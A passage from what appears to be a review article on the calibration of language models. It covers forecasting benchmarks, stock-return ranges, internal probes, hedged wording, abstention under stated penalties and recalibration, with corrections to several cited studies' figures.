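*OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to finance. The researchers asked models for 178 averages and similar statistics that the models were unlikely to have seen in print, because the researchers had calculated them for randomly chosen subgroups in large data sets. Sixty-one came from PitchBook, a database of company investments. One example is the average funding raised by non-technology companies outside the US with more than ten employees. The models, including o4-mini, o3-mini and Qwen3-235B, gave a probability distribution for each statistic.

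If a distribution is normal and well calibrated, about 1.3 standard deviations either side of its centre cover 80% of true values. On the PitchBook questions, even the best models needed three, so their ranges would have had to be more than twice as wide. This comparison is rough because the models used skewed distributions for some quantities. On salaries, the models were underconfident. Their uncertainty did not reliably show which PitchBook estimates were more accurate, and changes to the prompt and other settings made no important difference.

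The estimates were still useful. About half the time on PitchBook questions, o4-mini's estimate was closer to the truth than the average of 30 randomly drawn companies. In 82% of cases, combining the model's distribution with those 30 companies beat using the companies alone. An analyst could reasonably start from such an estimate, but shouldn't accept its range without checking it.

### Ranges for stock returns

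When a model is tested on past stock returns, its training data may have included the outcomes. To guard against this, Chen, Green and colleagues (2024) removed names and dates in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*. They gave GPT-4o up to ten years of a stock's monthly returns and asked for the expected return next month, along with a low and a high figure that should contain the actual return 80% of the time. They did this for about 10,000 combinations of stock and month between 1926 and 2023.

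The ranges contained 76.9% of the actual returns, so this 2024 model was only slightly overconfident. Chen and colleagues contrast this with an earlier survey of company executives, whose 80% ranges for the overall market held only 36% of outcomes. The executives had a different task, though, and no table of returns in front of them. A more telling comparison is with a rule that needs no model. Using the 10th and 90th percentiles of each stock's own past returns as the range gave 79.0% coverage. (All the stocks came from just 100 months, and stocks tend to move together, so the difference of two points is less certain than 10,000 cases would suggest.)

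GPT-4o probably did so much better here than the small models did on FermiEval because the prompt contained the spread of past returns, so it didn't have to estimate its own uncertainty. The centres of its ranges were less accurate than their widths. It forecast an average return of 2.2% a month, twice the actual 1.1%.

In one experiment, GPT-4o ranked ten stocks by their likely return over the next week and gave an average confidence of 73%. Taking that confidence into account didn't make the forecasts more accurate. The model put the most weight on the latest week's return, but real returns tended to reverse slightly, so on average the stocks it ranked higher did worse. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) found the same pattern with monthly returns. It also points out that a model that had memorized the outcomes would tend to make profitable forecasts, so the pattern is some evidence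 that the outcomes didn't leak from the training data.

None of these studies tests advice that has no single right answer, such as how much of a saver's pension to put in shares. If a model recommends 60% and states 90% confidence, later events can't show whether the 90% was justified, because a good allocation can lose money and the choice depends on how much loss the saver can bear. But researchers could score some of the claims behind the advice. For example, a model could state the probability that the portfolio will lose more than a fifth of its value within a year, and researchers could check such probabilities over many portfolios and periods. For a pension 30 years away, the model has few comparable cases from which to estimate a probability, which is the situation Knight described.

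### Prediction markets

Another way to guard against leakage is to ask about events that happen after a model's training ends. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) introduces KalshiBench, a test of 300 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi, a US exchange where people bet on events. All the questions closed after 1 October 2025. Nel reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 and between 0.284 and 0.395 for four other models. Only Claude had a better Brier score than a forecaster who gave every question a 40% chance of "yes", which was the actual share of "yes" outcomes.

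Most of these calibration errors are probably too high because of how the answers were scored. Each model had to answer "yes" or "no" and then give its confidence that the answer was "yes". A model that answers "no" and is 95% sure should therefore write 5, but the published tables suggest that most models often wrote 95.

| Model | Answered "yes" | Gave "yes" 50% or more | Published ECE | Accuracy | Mean confidence in either direction |
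|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 109 | 123 | 0.120 | 69.3% | 73.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96 | 257 | 0.284 | 64.3% | 73.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72 | 180 | 0.297 | 65.7% | 81.7% |
| Kimi-K2 | 81 | 222 | 0.298 | 67.1% | 79.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69 | 299 | 0.395 | 65.3% | 80.1% |

GPT-5.2 answered "yes" only 69 times but seems to have given "yes" a probability of at least 50% on all but one question. Those probabilities were almost certainly its confidence in whichever answer it gave.

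The last column avoids most of this problem, because it counts both 5 and 95 as 95% confidence. Compared with accuracy, it shows overconfidence of about 4 points for Claude, 9 for DeepSeek, 12 for Kimi, 15 for GPT-5.2 and 16 for Qwen. The models were also wrong in 15% to 32% of the answers they gave with more than 90% confidence. All of them were therefore overconfident, but much less than the published ECEs imply. For GPT-5.2, the published error rates suggest a Brier score of roughly 0.25 instead of the reported 0.433. Even on this more generous reading, GPT-5.2 only did about as well as a forecast that gave every question a 40% chance, which would score 0.24. Nel's conclusion that longer reasoning makes calibration worse rests largely on GPT-5.2's ECE, and it doesn't hold after this correction.

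KalshiBench has few finance questions. Sports, politics and entertainment make up more than 60% of the benchmark. Claude was right on 6 of 8 questions about financial markets, 2 of 4 about the economy and 4 of 11 about cryptocurrency. These 23 questions are too few to show whether Claude was better or worse calibrated on finance than on other topics.

### Bots and professional forecasters

KalshiBench is a year old, and AI forecasting has improved a great deal since it came out. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments called FutureEval on live questions, which rules out leakage because nobody knows the answers yet. Many of the questions concern business, such as one from spring 2026 about how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter.

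The competitors are bots, programs that use language models to search for news and produce forecasts. Metaculus combines the forecasts of the ten best bots and compares them with the combined forecasts of ten professional forecasters. A score of 0 means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a summer score of −0.26, a difference far too small to be statistically significant (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

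Metaculus warns that a result like this, often called a statistical tie, does not prove equal skill. In spring, the 95% interval on 99 shared questions ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so either team could have been somewhat better. There is much stronger evidence that the gap has shrunk since 2025 than that it has closed.

Equal scores also don't show that the bots are calibrated. In the dosing example, a model that was overconfident by 10 points had the same Brier score as a perfectly calibrated one, because it was better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Under any proper scoring rule, this ability can offset worse calibration, and the spring report gives no separate measure of the bots' calibration.

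Even if the bots proved well calibrated, that might be partly due to the software around the models. The winning bot in spring ran several kinds of news research and combined the results of multiple runs, which tends to make forecasts less extreme. An investor who asks a chatbot for a single probability gets a forecast closer to those of the simple bots that Metaculus builds, which give one model a news summary and a fixed prompt. The best of these in spring used GPT-5.1, and none finished in the top ten.

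## Whether models register uncertainty they do not express

When a model states 95% confidence in a wrong answer, it may have no better estimate of its accuracy, or it may have one internally that it doesn't express. The difference matters to developers because they can try to extract a better estimate only if one exists. The Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence* describes two similar explanations: models don't recognise their errors, or they do but answer confidently anyway because training has taught them to please people.

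The claim that a model "knows" when it is likely to be wrong can mean several things. In the dosing example, it could mean any of these:

- The internal state carries information about likely errors. Someone who reads the numbers inside the model can predict, better than chance, when its dose is wrong.
- The model can report that information. When the doctor asks for a percentage, the model states lower ones for its wrong doses.
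- The model's ordinary prose conveys it. When the doctor asks only for the dose, wrong doses come with more hedging than right ones.

Evidence that a model registers uncertainty internally does not show that it can express it. Token probabilities separated GPT-4o's right and wrong exam answers much better than its stated confidence did, so its internal state held information that the stated numbers left out. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025) treats the model's own statement as the true test, because otherwise an outside observer has to infer the uncertainty.

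### The claim that models know what they know

The best-known evidence comes from Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They worked mainly with Anthropic base models of up to 52 billion parameters and used two measures. P(True), which an earlier section described, is the probability that the model gives to "true" when it sees a proposed answer. P(IK), short for "I know", is a prediction that the model makes from the question alone, before it has any answer to judge. The researchers trained it as follows:

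1. The model answers each trivia question 30 times.
2. The researchers count the right answers. If 20 of the 30 are right, the target for that question is two thirds.
3. They add an extra output to the model and train it to predict this share from the question.

On new trivia questions, the largest model's P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.864. After training only on trivia, its AUROC was 0.928 on arithmetic, 0.687 on programming and 0.606 on predicting the last word of a story passage. Its predictions for the story passages were far too low, and their Brier score of 0.431 was worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%. Training on all four tasks raised the AUROC on the passages to 0.853.

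P(True) was poorly calibrated when the model saw only a question and its own answer. It improved when the prompt included solved examples from the same test and, on short questions, when the model could compare the answer with several of its other attempts.

These results are good evidence that a model's internal state carries information about its likely errors, but weaker evidence that the model can report this information, because P(IK) needs special training and an extra output that no user sees. Kadavath and colleagues also tried training the model to state a percentage in words, but early experiments showed no major gains and they kept the extra output.

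"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" acknowledges that P(IK) may partly measure how hard a question is for any model. A question about an obscure drug looks difficult whether or not this particular model has learned the dose. To check, the paper compared two models of similar ability that had trained on different text. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's, but the effect was small. The "Mostly" in the title is fair for base models of 2022 on familiar tasks, but too strong for new tasks.

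### Reading the strength of evidence from inside a model

The models that Polzak and colleagues tested rarely concluded that a treatment's effect was uncertain, but their internal representations might still have encoded that the evidence was weak. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) used linear probes to look for such a signal.

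As a model reads a sentence, each of its layers represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. A linear probe gives every number a weight and adds up the results. To estimate an evidence grade $k$ from a hidden state $h$, it calculates

$$p_k = \frac{e^{w_k \cdot h + b_k}}{\sum_j e^{w_j \cdot h + b_j}},$$

where $w_k$ is the list of weights for that grade and $b_k$ is a constant. The researcher finds the weights from labelled examples and tests them on new ones, without changing the model. If the probe succeeds, the hidden state contains something that goes along with the label. The model itself may make no use of it.

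Tayebi Arasteh collected 45,134 short clinical claims from six public sources. Of these, 20,611 had a grade of high, moderate, low or very low for the strength of their evidence. The study tested 22 open-weight models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, including medical and reasoning models. A probe read each model's hidden state at the end of a claim, and in a separate test the model had to state the grade.

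The probes did better than chance for every model, with a median AUROC of 71.8 (chance is 50). The models' stated grades were right 22.2% of the time, or 21.8% when the prompt included eight solved examples, compared with 25% for random guessing. The stated grades also had almost no correlation with the real ones (−0.03, compared with 0.34 for the probes). Tayebi Arasteh concludes that the models carry a signal about evidence strength that they don't express.

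The study's own controls show that this signal is mostly about wording:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe on new claims like those in its training | 71.8 |
| Classifier that only counts words and parts of words | 78.9 |
| Probe on clinical topics it had not trained on | 58.0 |
| Probe on a grading system it had not trained on | 52.0 |

A simple word count did better than the probes, which were close to useless under a new grading system. The smallest model gave the best result (75.7), which is odd if the probes were detecting an ability to judge evidence. Tayebi Arasteh also shifted six models' hidden states in the direction the probe associated with stronger evidence, but this changed the models' stated certainty no more than a shift in a random direction did.

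The failure of the stated grades is also limited evidence. About 96% of the graded claims come from a database of randomised trials, and their grades depend on how each trial ranked on an automatic risk-of-bias score. A model cannot tell from one sentence about a trial's result whether the trial was badly run. The probes could learn how wording correlated with these grades from 14,425 labelled claims, while the models had at most eight examples.

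The comparison with 25% is misleading too. Nearly half of the test claims (1,501 of 3,093) had the grade "low", so always answering "low" would have been right 48.5% of the time, slightly above the probes' median accuracy of 47%. The difference in accuracy between the probes and the stated grades is therefore poor evidence of hidden knowledge, and the correlations are a fairer comparison.

One control may underestimate what the hidden state contains. Adding the hidden state to the word counts lowered the AUROC by 5.6 points, but extra information can't make a prediction worse unless the classifier fits noise. The test therefore can't rule out that the hidden state contains information beyond the words. Larger models also tend to have longer hidden states, which makes fitting noise easier and might explain why the smallest model did best. Even so, the study gives little reason to think that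 models register how strong the evidence is without expressing it.

### Higher confidence in their own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that stated confidence can also depend on factors unrelated to accuracy, such as whether an answer appears to come from the model or from the user. P(True) was also 16 points higher for a model's "own" answers, so the effect isn't limited to the numbers and phrases that models write. The effect also appeared in GPT-5.2, with a difference of 8 to 22 points.

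The models rated all four options of each question separately. Only one can be right, so the ratings should add up to about 100%. The average total was between 135% and 243% when the options appeared as the user's answers, and between 198% and 315% when they appeared as the model's own.

The researchers suggest that a model implicitly treats its own output as reliable, on the assumption that it would have answered differently if it hadn't been confident. That would be a reasonable rule in normal use, because the chat versions of these models picked the right option 58% to 83% of the time, so a model's choice of an answer is evidence that it's right. Training to please the user doesn't appear to be the main influence, since it should make models more confident in the user's answers.

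The experiment made this rule unreliable by presenting every option as the model's own answer, including ones it would never have picked. A model with good access to its own knowledge should have given those options low confidence no matter who seemed to have proposed them. Part of the stated confidence therefore came from the model appearing to have chosen the answer.

### Likely accuracy or readiness to commit

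Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, examines what stated confidence measures. The study tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Gemma 4 31B and Gemini 3 Flash, on general knowledge and academic questions. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence, with no information about the next step. It then received its answer again and either committed to it, which meant a fictitious user would see it, or abstained.

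Kumaran then compared how well the original confidence predicted two things:

$$\text{gap} = \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{commit or abstain}} - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{right or wrong}}$$

Over 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and scale, the average gap was 0.16 for stated confidence and close to zero for token probabilities. Reasoning models showed about the same gap as the others. In the four models that answered without reasoning, stated confidence was also a weak guide to correctness, with an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.68, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for token probabilities.

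Stated confidence can predict whether a model commits to an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is correct, even if it is an honest estimate of accuracy. Suppose a model commits whenever its confidence is at least 70%. Its confidence then predicts its decisions perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but may predict correctness with an AUROC of only 0.65. The gap of 0.35 would show only that the model acts on its estimate and that the estimate isn't very good.

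Kumaran tried to rule this out by removing the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could predict. In the models that answered without reasoning, the remainder still predicted the decision to commit (median AUROC 0.64) but not whether the answer was right (0.49). When Kumaran instead removed the part of token probability that stated confidence could predict, the remainder predicted both (0.63 and 0.69).

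This is good evidence that stated confidence partly reflects something unrelated to accuracy, but it's less clear that this is a readiness to commit. A model could be estimating its accuracy and making the same mistake twice, for instance by treating a familiar-sounding drug as one whose dose it has learned. That would raise both its stated confidence and its readiness to commit without making the answer any more likely to be right. Kumaran accepts that a poor estimate of accuracy can still count as confidence.

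Probes of Gemma 4's hidden states support part of Kumaran's view. Immediately after the model answered, but before it was given the choice to commit or abstain, a probe predicted which it would choose with an AUROC of 0.94. A probe for whether the answer was correct reached only 0.66. At the end of the question, before the model answered, these figures were 0.68 and 0.53, so most of the signal about the later choice appeared once the model had answered.

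Kumaran also shifted Gemma 4's hidden state towards low stated confidence, after removing the part of that direction shared with token probability. The model then abstained more often, so this part of its internal state affects its behaviour, unlike the evidence-grade signal.

The correctness probe did about as well as a combination of Gemma 4's stated confidence and its token probabilities, so it gave no evidence that the model contained information about its errors beyond those two signals. A more complex probe might find some.

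### Hedging in ordinary answers

Doctors and clients rarely ask for a percentage, so they mostly depend on words such as "probably". In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) measured how informative those words are. They had people rate thousands of hedged sentences from 0 to 100, trained a small model to predict the ratings, and used it to score the wording of language models' answers to factual questions.

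The table shows how well each kind of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, by AUROC. Refusals count as zero confidence.

| Model | Question set | Ordinary wording | Told to hedge when unsure | Asked for a number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | SimpleQA | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5-mini | NQ-Open | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5-mini | PopQA | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | SimpleQA | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
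| GPT-OSS-120B | NQ-Open | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | PopQA | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

In all six comparisons, asking the models for a numerical confidence gave a better signal of whether an answer was correct than their ordinary wording did, so the models could report some uncertainty that their normal prose left out. Telling them to hedge recovered part of it. Qwen3-235B also improved, from an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.70 on SimpleQA. All of these models are from 2025 and were answering trivia questions, and a long legal memo gives more room to hedge than a one-line answer does.

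Reasoning models write much more before they answer, and users may take phrases such as "wait, let me check" as signs of doubt. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) tested whether such phrases match the model's internal confidence, using seven models and five question sets, one of which, LegalBench, tests legal reasoning. Another model scored how decisively each reasoning step was worded, from 0 to 1. The researchers compared this score with three measures of confidence, taken from hidden states, token probabilities and agreement between resampled steps.

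Training on long examples of reasoning made Llama-3.1-8B sound less sure without lowering its internal confidence. On graduate-level science questions, its decisiveness fell from 0.80 to 0.46, while its confidence rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.89 measured by hidden states and from 0.74 to 0.79 measured by token probabilities. Qwen2.5-7B also became much less decisive, but this was partly matched by a fall in its token-based confidence, from 0.91 to 0.82.

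Decisive wording was also a poor guide to accuracy across subjects. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 got 76% of the LegalBench questions right, with an average decisiveness of 0.67. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, it got 6% right with a decisiveness of 0.68. For QwQ-32B, accuracy fell from 82% to 11% and decisiveness from 0.62 to 0.55. (Many individual steps may be correct even when the final answer is wrong, so decisiveness shouldn't be expected to fall as far as accuracy.)

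How well a model's wording appears to match its internal confidence depends on how that confidence is measured. Across whole chains of reasoning, decisiveness correlated at 0.63 with token-based confidence but only 0.10 with agreement. Gani and colleagues point out that token probabilities track the surface form of the text, so some of the higher correlation may come from wording alone. Their prompts, some of which told the models they had good insight into their own confidence, made answers more accurate but didn't improve the match between wording and confidence.

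Reasoning text may not be meant to convey confidence. Writing "wait" can be a habit that makes the model recheck a step, whether or not the step is doubtful. The final answer matters more to a client, but this study mainly scored the reasoning before it.

### Revising a self-assessment after a task

A person who struggles through a test usually lowers their estimate of how well they did. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do the same. In one study, 164 people and two chatbots guessed what quick hand-drawn sketches showed. After five practice sketches with feedback, they predicted how many of the next 20 they would get right. They then did those 20 without feedback and estimated how many they had got right. Each chatbot did the task 30 times in May and June 2024.

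| | Right out of 20 | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |

Both chatbots became more overconfident after the task. ChatGPT-4's estimates were off by an average of 1.5 sketches beforehand and 3.7 afterwards, while people's average error fell modestly, from 3.0 to 2.4.

ChatGPT-4's confidence ratings for individual guesses separated right guesses from wrong ones about as well as people's ratings did, with an AUROC of 0.76 compared with 0.79. But its overall level of confidence was miscalibrated, especially in its final estimate for the whole task, which didn't reflect the useful information in those ratings.

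*AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Bittel's summary of the research for Carnegie Mellon, emphasises that only people adjusted their expectations. It leaves out that chatbots estimated their own performance accurately in two of the other studies. ChatGPT-3.5 estimated that it would get 67% of its American football predictions right, and got 66%. Gemini 1.0 Ultra estimated that it would predict 6.1 of nine Oscar winners correctly, and got 6.1. In both studies, the chatbots' self-assessments were about as accurate as people's, or more so. Neither study included an estimate before the task, so they can't show whether the chatbots would have revised one.

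All these models are old, and reading sketches was a new and unreliable skill for chatbots in 2024. The experiment is worth repeating with current models on a set of clinical cases, since a doctor may well ask a model to review a whole day's answers.

### What would count as self-knowledge

A model can seem to know its limits by picking up surface cues, such as an unusual drug name or cautious wording in a claim. These cues are useful, but they fail when a hard question looks easy. Evidence of something deeper would have to pass stricter tests:

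- The signal should beat a predictor that sees only the words of the question and answer. The evidence-grade probes failed this test.
- It should predict the model's own errors, and not just difficulty in general. Researchers could take two equally accurate models and keep only the questions that exactly one of them gets right. If each model's confidence is higher on its own successes than on the other's, general difficulty can't be the reason. The comparison by Kadavath and colleagues points this way, but only weakly.
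- It should follow changes in what the model knows. If a developer teaches a model the reduced dose of one drug, its confidence should rise for that drug and stay the same for similar drugs that it hasn't learned. Kadavath and colleagues found that P(IK) rose when the prompt included a relevant source, which is a much easier test because the model could read the answer.
- It should work on subjects that played no part in training the probe or the extra output.

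We could conclude that a model can report this knowledge only if its stated confidence passed the same tests and did not change when the answer appeared to come from someone else.

Disputed professional questions need a different test, because there may be no error to predict. The pairs of open and resolved court conflicts suggested earlier would also work here, if both questions in a pair used nearly identical words. If a probe could distinguish open from resolved conflicts in areas of law it wasn't trained on, and did so better than a word count, that would be good evidence that the model registers when the law is unsettled.

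## Deciding which answers to trust, check or withhold

A doctor who gets a drug dose from a model can use it straight away or look it up first. The model's confidence can help the doctor decide, but the decision also depends on how much harm an error could do.

### When an answer is worth checking

Suppose that a check costs 1 and always finds the right answer. Using a right answer unchecked costs nothing, and using a wrong one costs $k$. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, using it unchecked costs $k(1-p)$ on average, which is cheaper than checking when

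$$k(1-p) < 1, \quad \text{or} \quad p > 1 - \frac{1}{k}.$$

At $k = 10$ the threshold is 90%. The same rule tells a model when to withhold an answer, because a user who gets no answer has to look it up. (Requiring two models to agree on a legal holding, as Demir did, is another way of choosing which answers need a check.)

Overconfidence does harm when this threshold lies between the model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. The dosing model stated 95% confidence on 80 answers and got 85% of them right. At $k = 10$ those answers pass the threshold, but using one costs 1.5 on average, while checking it costs 1. At $k = 5$ the threshold is 80%, and the doctor should use the answers whether their accuracy is 95% or 85%. This table shows the total cost of all 100 answers if the doctor follows the rule.

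| $k$ | Threshold | Cost using stated confidence | Cost using actual accuracy | Cost of checking everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67% | 60 | 56 | 100 |
| 5 | 80% | 80 | 80 | 100 |
| 10 | 90% | 140 | 100 | 100 |
| 30 | 97% | 100 | 100 | 100 |

At $k = 10$, a doctor who trusts the model's stated confidence does worse than one who ignores it and checks every answer. Correcting the confidence removes that loss, but the doctor still has to check every answer because neither group of answers reaches 90% accuracy. To reduce the number of checks, the model's confidence would have to better separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

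A check on an unsettled question may not find the answer, so it is worth its cost only if $k$ times the reduction in the chance of error is more than 1. For the disputed tax deduction, a second lawyer's opinion might lower the chance of wrongly predicting the ruling from 33% to 30%. At $k = 10$, the opinion would save on average only 0.3 times what it costs. The company would probably gain more from an explanation of both readings, which would let it prepare for either ruling.

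### Why common tests reward guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. Because wrong answers and abstentions score the same, $k = 1$ and the threshold is zero. A model therefore scores best by answering every question, however low its confidence.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) that this is one reason models keep making confident errors. An earlier version of the paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it answers almost everything and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors.

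The paper also attributes many of the errors to arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that a base model can't work out from general patterns. Under the paper's assumptions, the model's error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share that appears exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to abstain on these questions, but tests that treat abstentions as errors discourage this.

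The argument about scoring is right about what these tests reward, but it doesn't show how much of today's overconfidence the tests cause. Some developers now also report scores that penalise errors, such as AA-Omniscience.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. A right answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above $t$. A penalty of 9 gives a threshold of 90%, the same as $k = 10$. They tested this on SimpleQA with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, presenting the rule to the models as a reward for abstaining. All four abstained more as the threshold rose.

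A simple safeguard is to have the model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagree. In tests with ordinary scoring, this lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering.

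### Whether models act on their confidence

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether models use their confidence when deciding to abstain. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) conclude that they do. They converted 1,000 SimpleQA questions to multiple choice and asked each one twice, first with four options and then with a fifth option to abstain. GPT-4o's confidence in the first round, measured by its token probabilities, predicted its abstentions in the second much better than question difficulty did. An extra 10 percentage points of confidence made abstention about 12 points less likely. When told to abstain below a stated level of confidence, models abstained more often as that level rose.

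Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion using the RiskEval test. Ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, answered mathematical, scientific and expert-level questions. The prompt specified 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty of up to 100 points for an error. The models abstained hardly any more often as the penalty rose. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5-nano stated 51% confidence on average. At penalties of 10 or more, where answering makes sense only above about 91% confidence, about 80% of its decisions to answer or abstain went against its stated confidence.

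Differences in design probably explain most of the disagreement. One difference is that Kumaran and colleagues mainly examine which questions a model skips, while RiskEval tests whether it skips more of them when errors are penalized more heavily. A model that skipped the ten questions it was least certain about, whatever the penalty, would support both conclusions.

The prompts also differed. Kumaran and colleagues either gave models the confidence threshold or warned them that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". RiskEval asked for the model's "best answer" and left it to work out the threshold from the penalty. A second RiskEval prompt, which told models to abstain if they were not confident enough but didn't specify how confident they had to be, made almost no difference.

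Kumaran and colleagues also chose models and prompts that produced more abstentions. They left out Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained on only 4% of questions. In the threshold test, Gemma 3 27B rarely abstained with their usual prompt, so they wrote 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstentions at the highest threshold. Because of this selection, their results show how abstention works but not how common it is.

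In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on which differences matter. They asked GPT-5 mini, one of the RiskEval models, short factual questions and varied the payoffs they stated to it. Whenever it abstained, they made it guess to see whether the answer it had withheld was right or wrong. The threshold column is calculated from the payoffs.

| Right answer | Wrong answer | Abstention | Implied threshold | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld |
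|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 70% | 48% | 10% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 99% | 47% | 9% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 1% | 40% | 6% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | never answer | 78% | 32% |

Making the penalty for wrong answers 100 times as large had no effect on GPT-5 mini, although it should have made the model withhold nearly everything. Raising the reward for abstaining had a big effect. But at a reward of 40, abstaining scores more than a right answer, so the model should always have abstained, and it still gave 68% of the answers it could get right. It seems to have responded to how attractive the prompt made abstaining sound, without working out the best policy. RiskEval offered no reward for abstaining, which may be why the models it tested rarely abstained.

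*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) likewise concludes from earlier studies that the way a prompt offers abstention can matter more than the stakes. It reports that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions in one test with a threshold of 10%. If each question had four options, a random guess would have had a 25% chance of being right, which is above that threshold.

A model can also use its confidence to abstain and still choose poorly which answers to withhold. In the second round of the study by Kumaran and colleagues, GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions, but its accuracy on the rest was only 69%, compared with 64% on all questions in the first round. If its answers otherwise stayed the same between rounds, it withheld about 63% of its wrong answers and 53% of its right ones.

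The researchers also shifted Gemma 3 27B's hidden state towards low or high confidence. Its abstention rate fell from 66.5% at the low-confidence extreme to 7.0% at the high-confidence extreme, while its accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59% to 54%. The change in abstention is unsurprising, because the researchers had found the direction of the shift by comparing cases where the model strongly preferred an answer to abstaining with cases where it preferred one only slightly.

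A more reliable approach is to have separate software compare the model's stated confidence with the threshold. In RiskEval, this improved every model's score. On Humanity's Last Exam, at penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's score rose from −0.54 to −0.09, where never answering scores 0. But all ten models still scored below zero because their stated confidence was too high. The method works well only if the confidence is roughly calibrated.

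### Recalibration with known answers

The simplest correction replaces each stated confidence with the accuracy measured at that level, so the dosing model's 95% becomes 85%. For token probabilities, researchers usually fit a temperature. Kumaran and colleagues fitted a temperature of 4.1 for GPT-4o, using 1,000 questions with known answers. If there were only two options, this would turn 99.9% into 84%. After the correction, GPT-4o's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.046.

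Recalibration removed most of the calibration error on medical questions in Arabic and English, and most of GPT-4's calibration error on federal court cases. But a hospital would need many graded answers to set a high threshold. With 80 answers, a measured accuracy of 85% has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the true accuracy could still be above 90%. The right correction also depends on the mix of questions. In the harder version of the dosing test, answers given at 95% confidence were right only 74% of the time, so lowering the stated confidence to 85% would still leave it too high.

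Where experts disagree, a developer could recalibrate the model's confidence against the answers of randomly chosen experts. A corrected confidence of 67% would then mean that about two thirds of experts would give the same answer as the model.

### Asking for confidence before the answer

Models may be less overconfident if they estimate their chances of being right before answering. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, showed models ten questions, asked how many they could answer correctly, and had them answer the questions in a separate prompt. The table gives the average ECE over nine sets of physics, chemistry and biology questions.

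| Model | Confidence with each answer | Estimate for ten questions, after answering | Estimate for ten questions, before answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.232 | 0.179 | 0.132 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.332 | 0.387 | 0.138 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.270 | 0.247 | 0.145 |

These averages come from the paper's results for each subject, because its summary column swaps the figures for GPT-4o and Claude. The 58% improvement listed for GPT-4o is Claude's, and GPT-4o's was 43%.

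The last two columns make the fairest comparison, since both cover ten questions at a time. Asking first improved calibration for all three models on average, but worsened it for Llama and Claude on college biology, where they answered about 90% of the questions correctly. Llama's ECE on that set rose from 0.05 to 0.17, and Claude's from 0.08 to 0.17. The method seems to lower confidence in general, which improves calibration on hard questions but worsens it on easy ones.

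The models date from 2024, and the study included no medical, legal or financial questions. A single estimate for ten questions also doesn't tell a doctor which of the ten answers to check. On disputed questions, a model can give its estimate without an answer key, but nobody can judge that estimate without first choosing what to compare it with.

### Stating the stakes in the prompt

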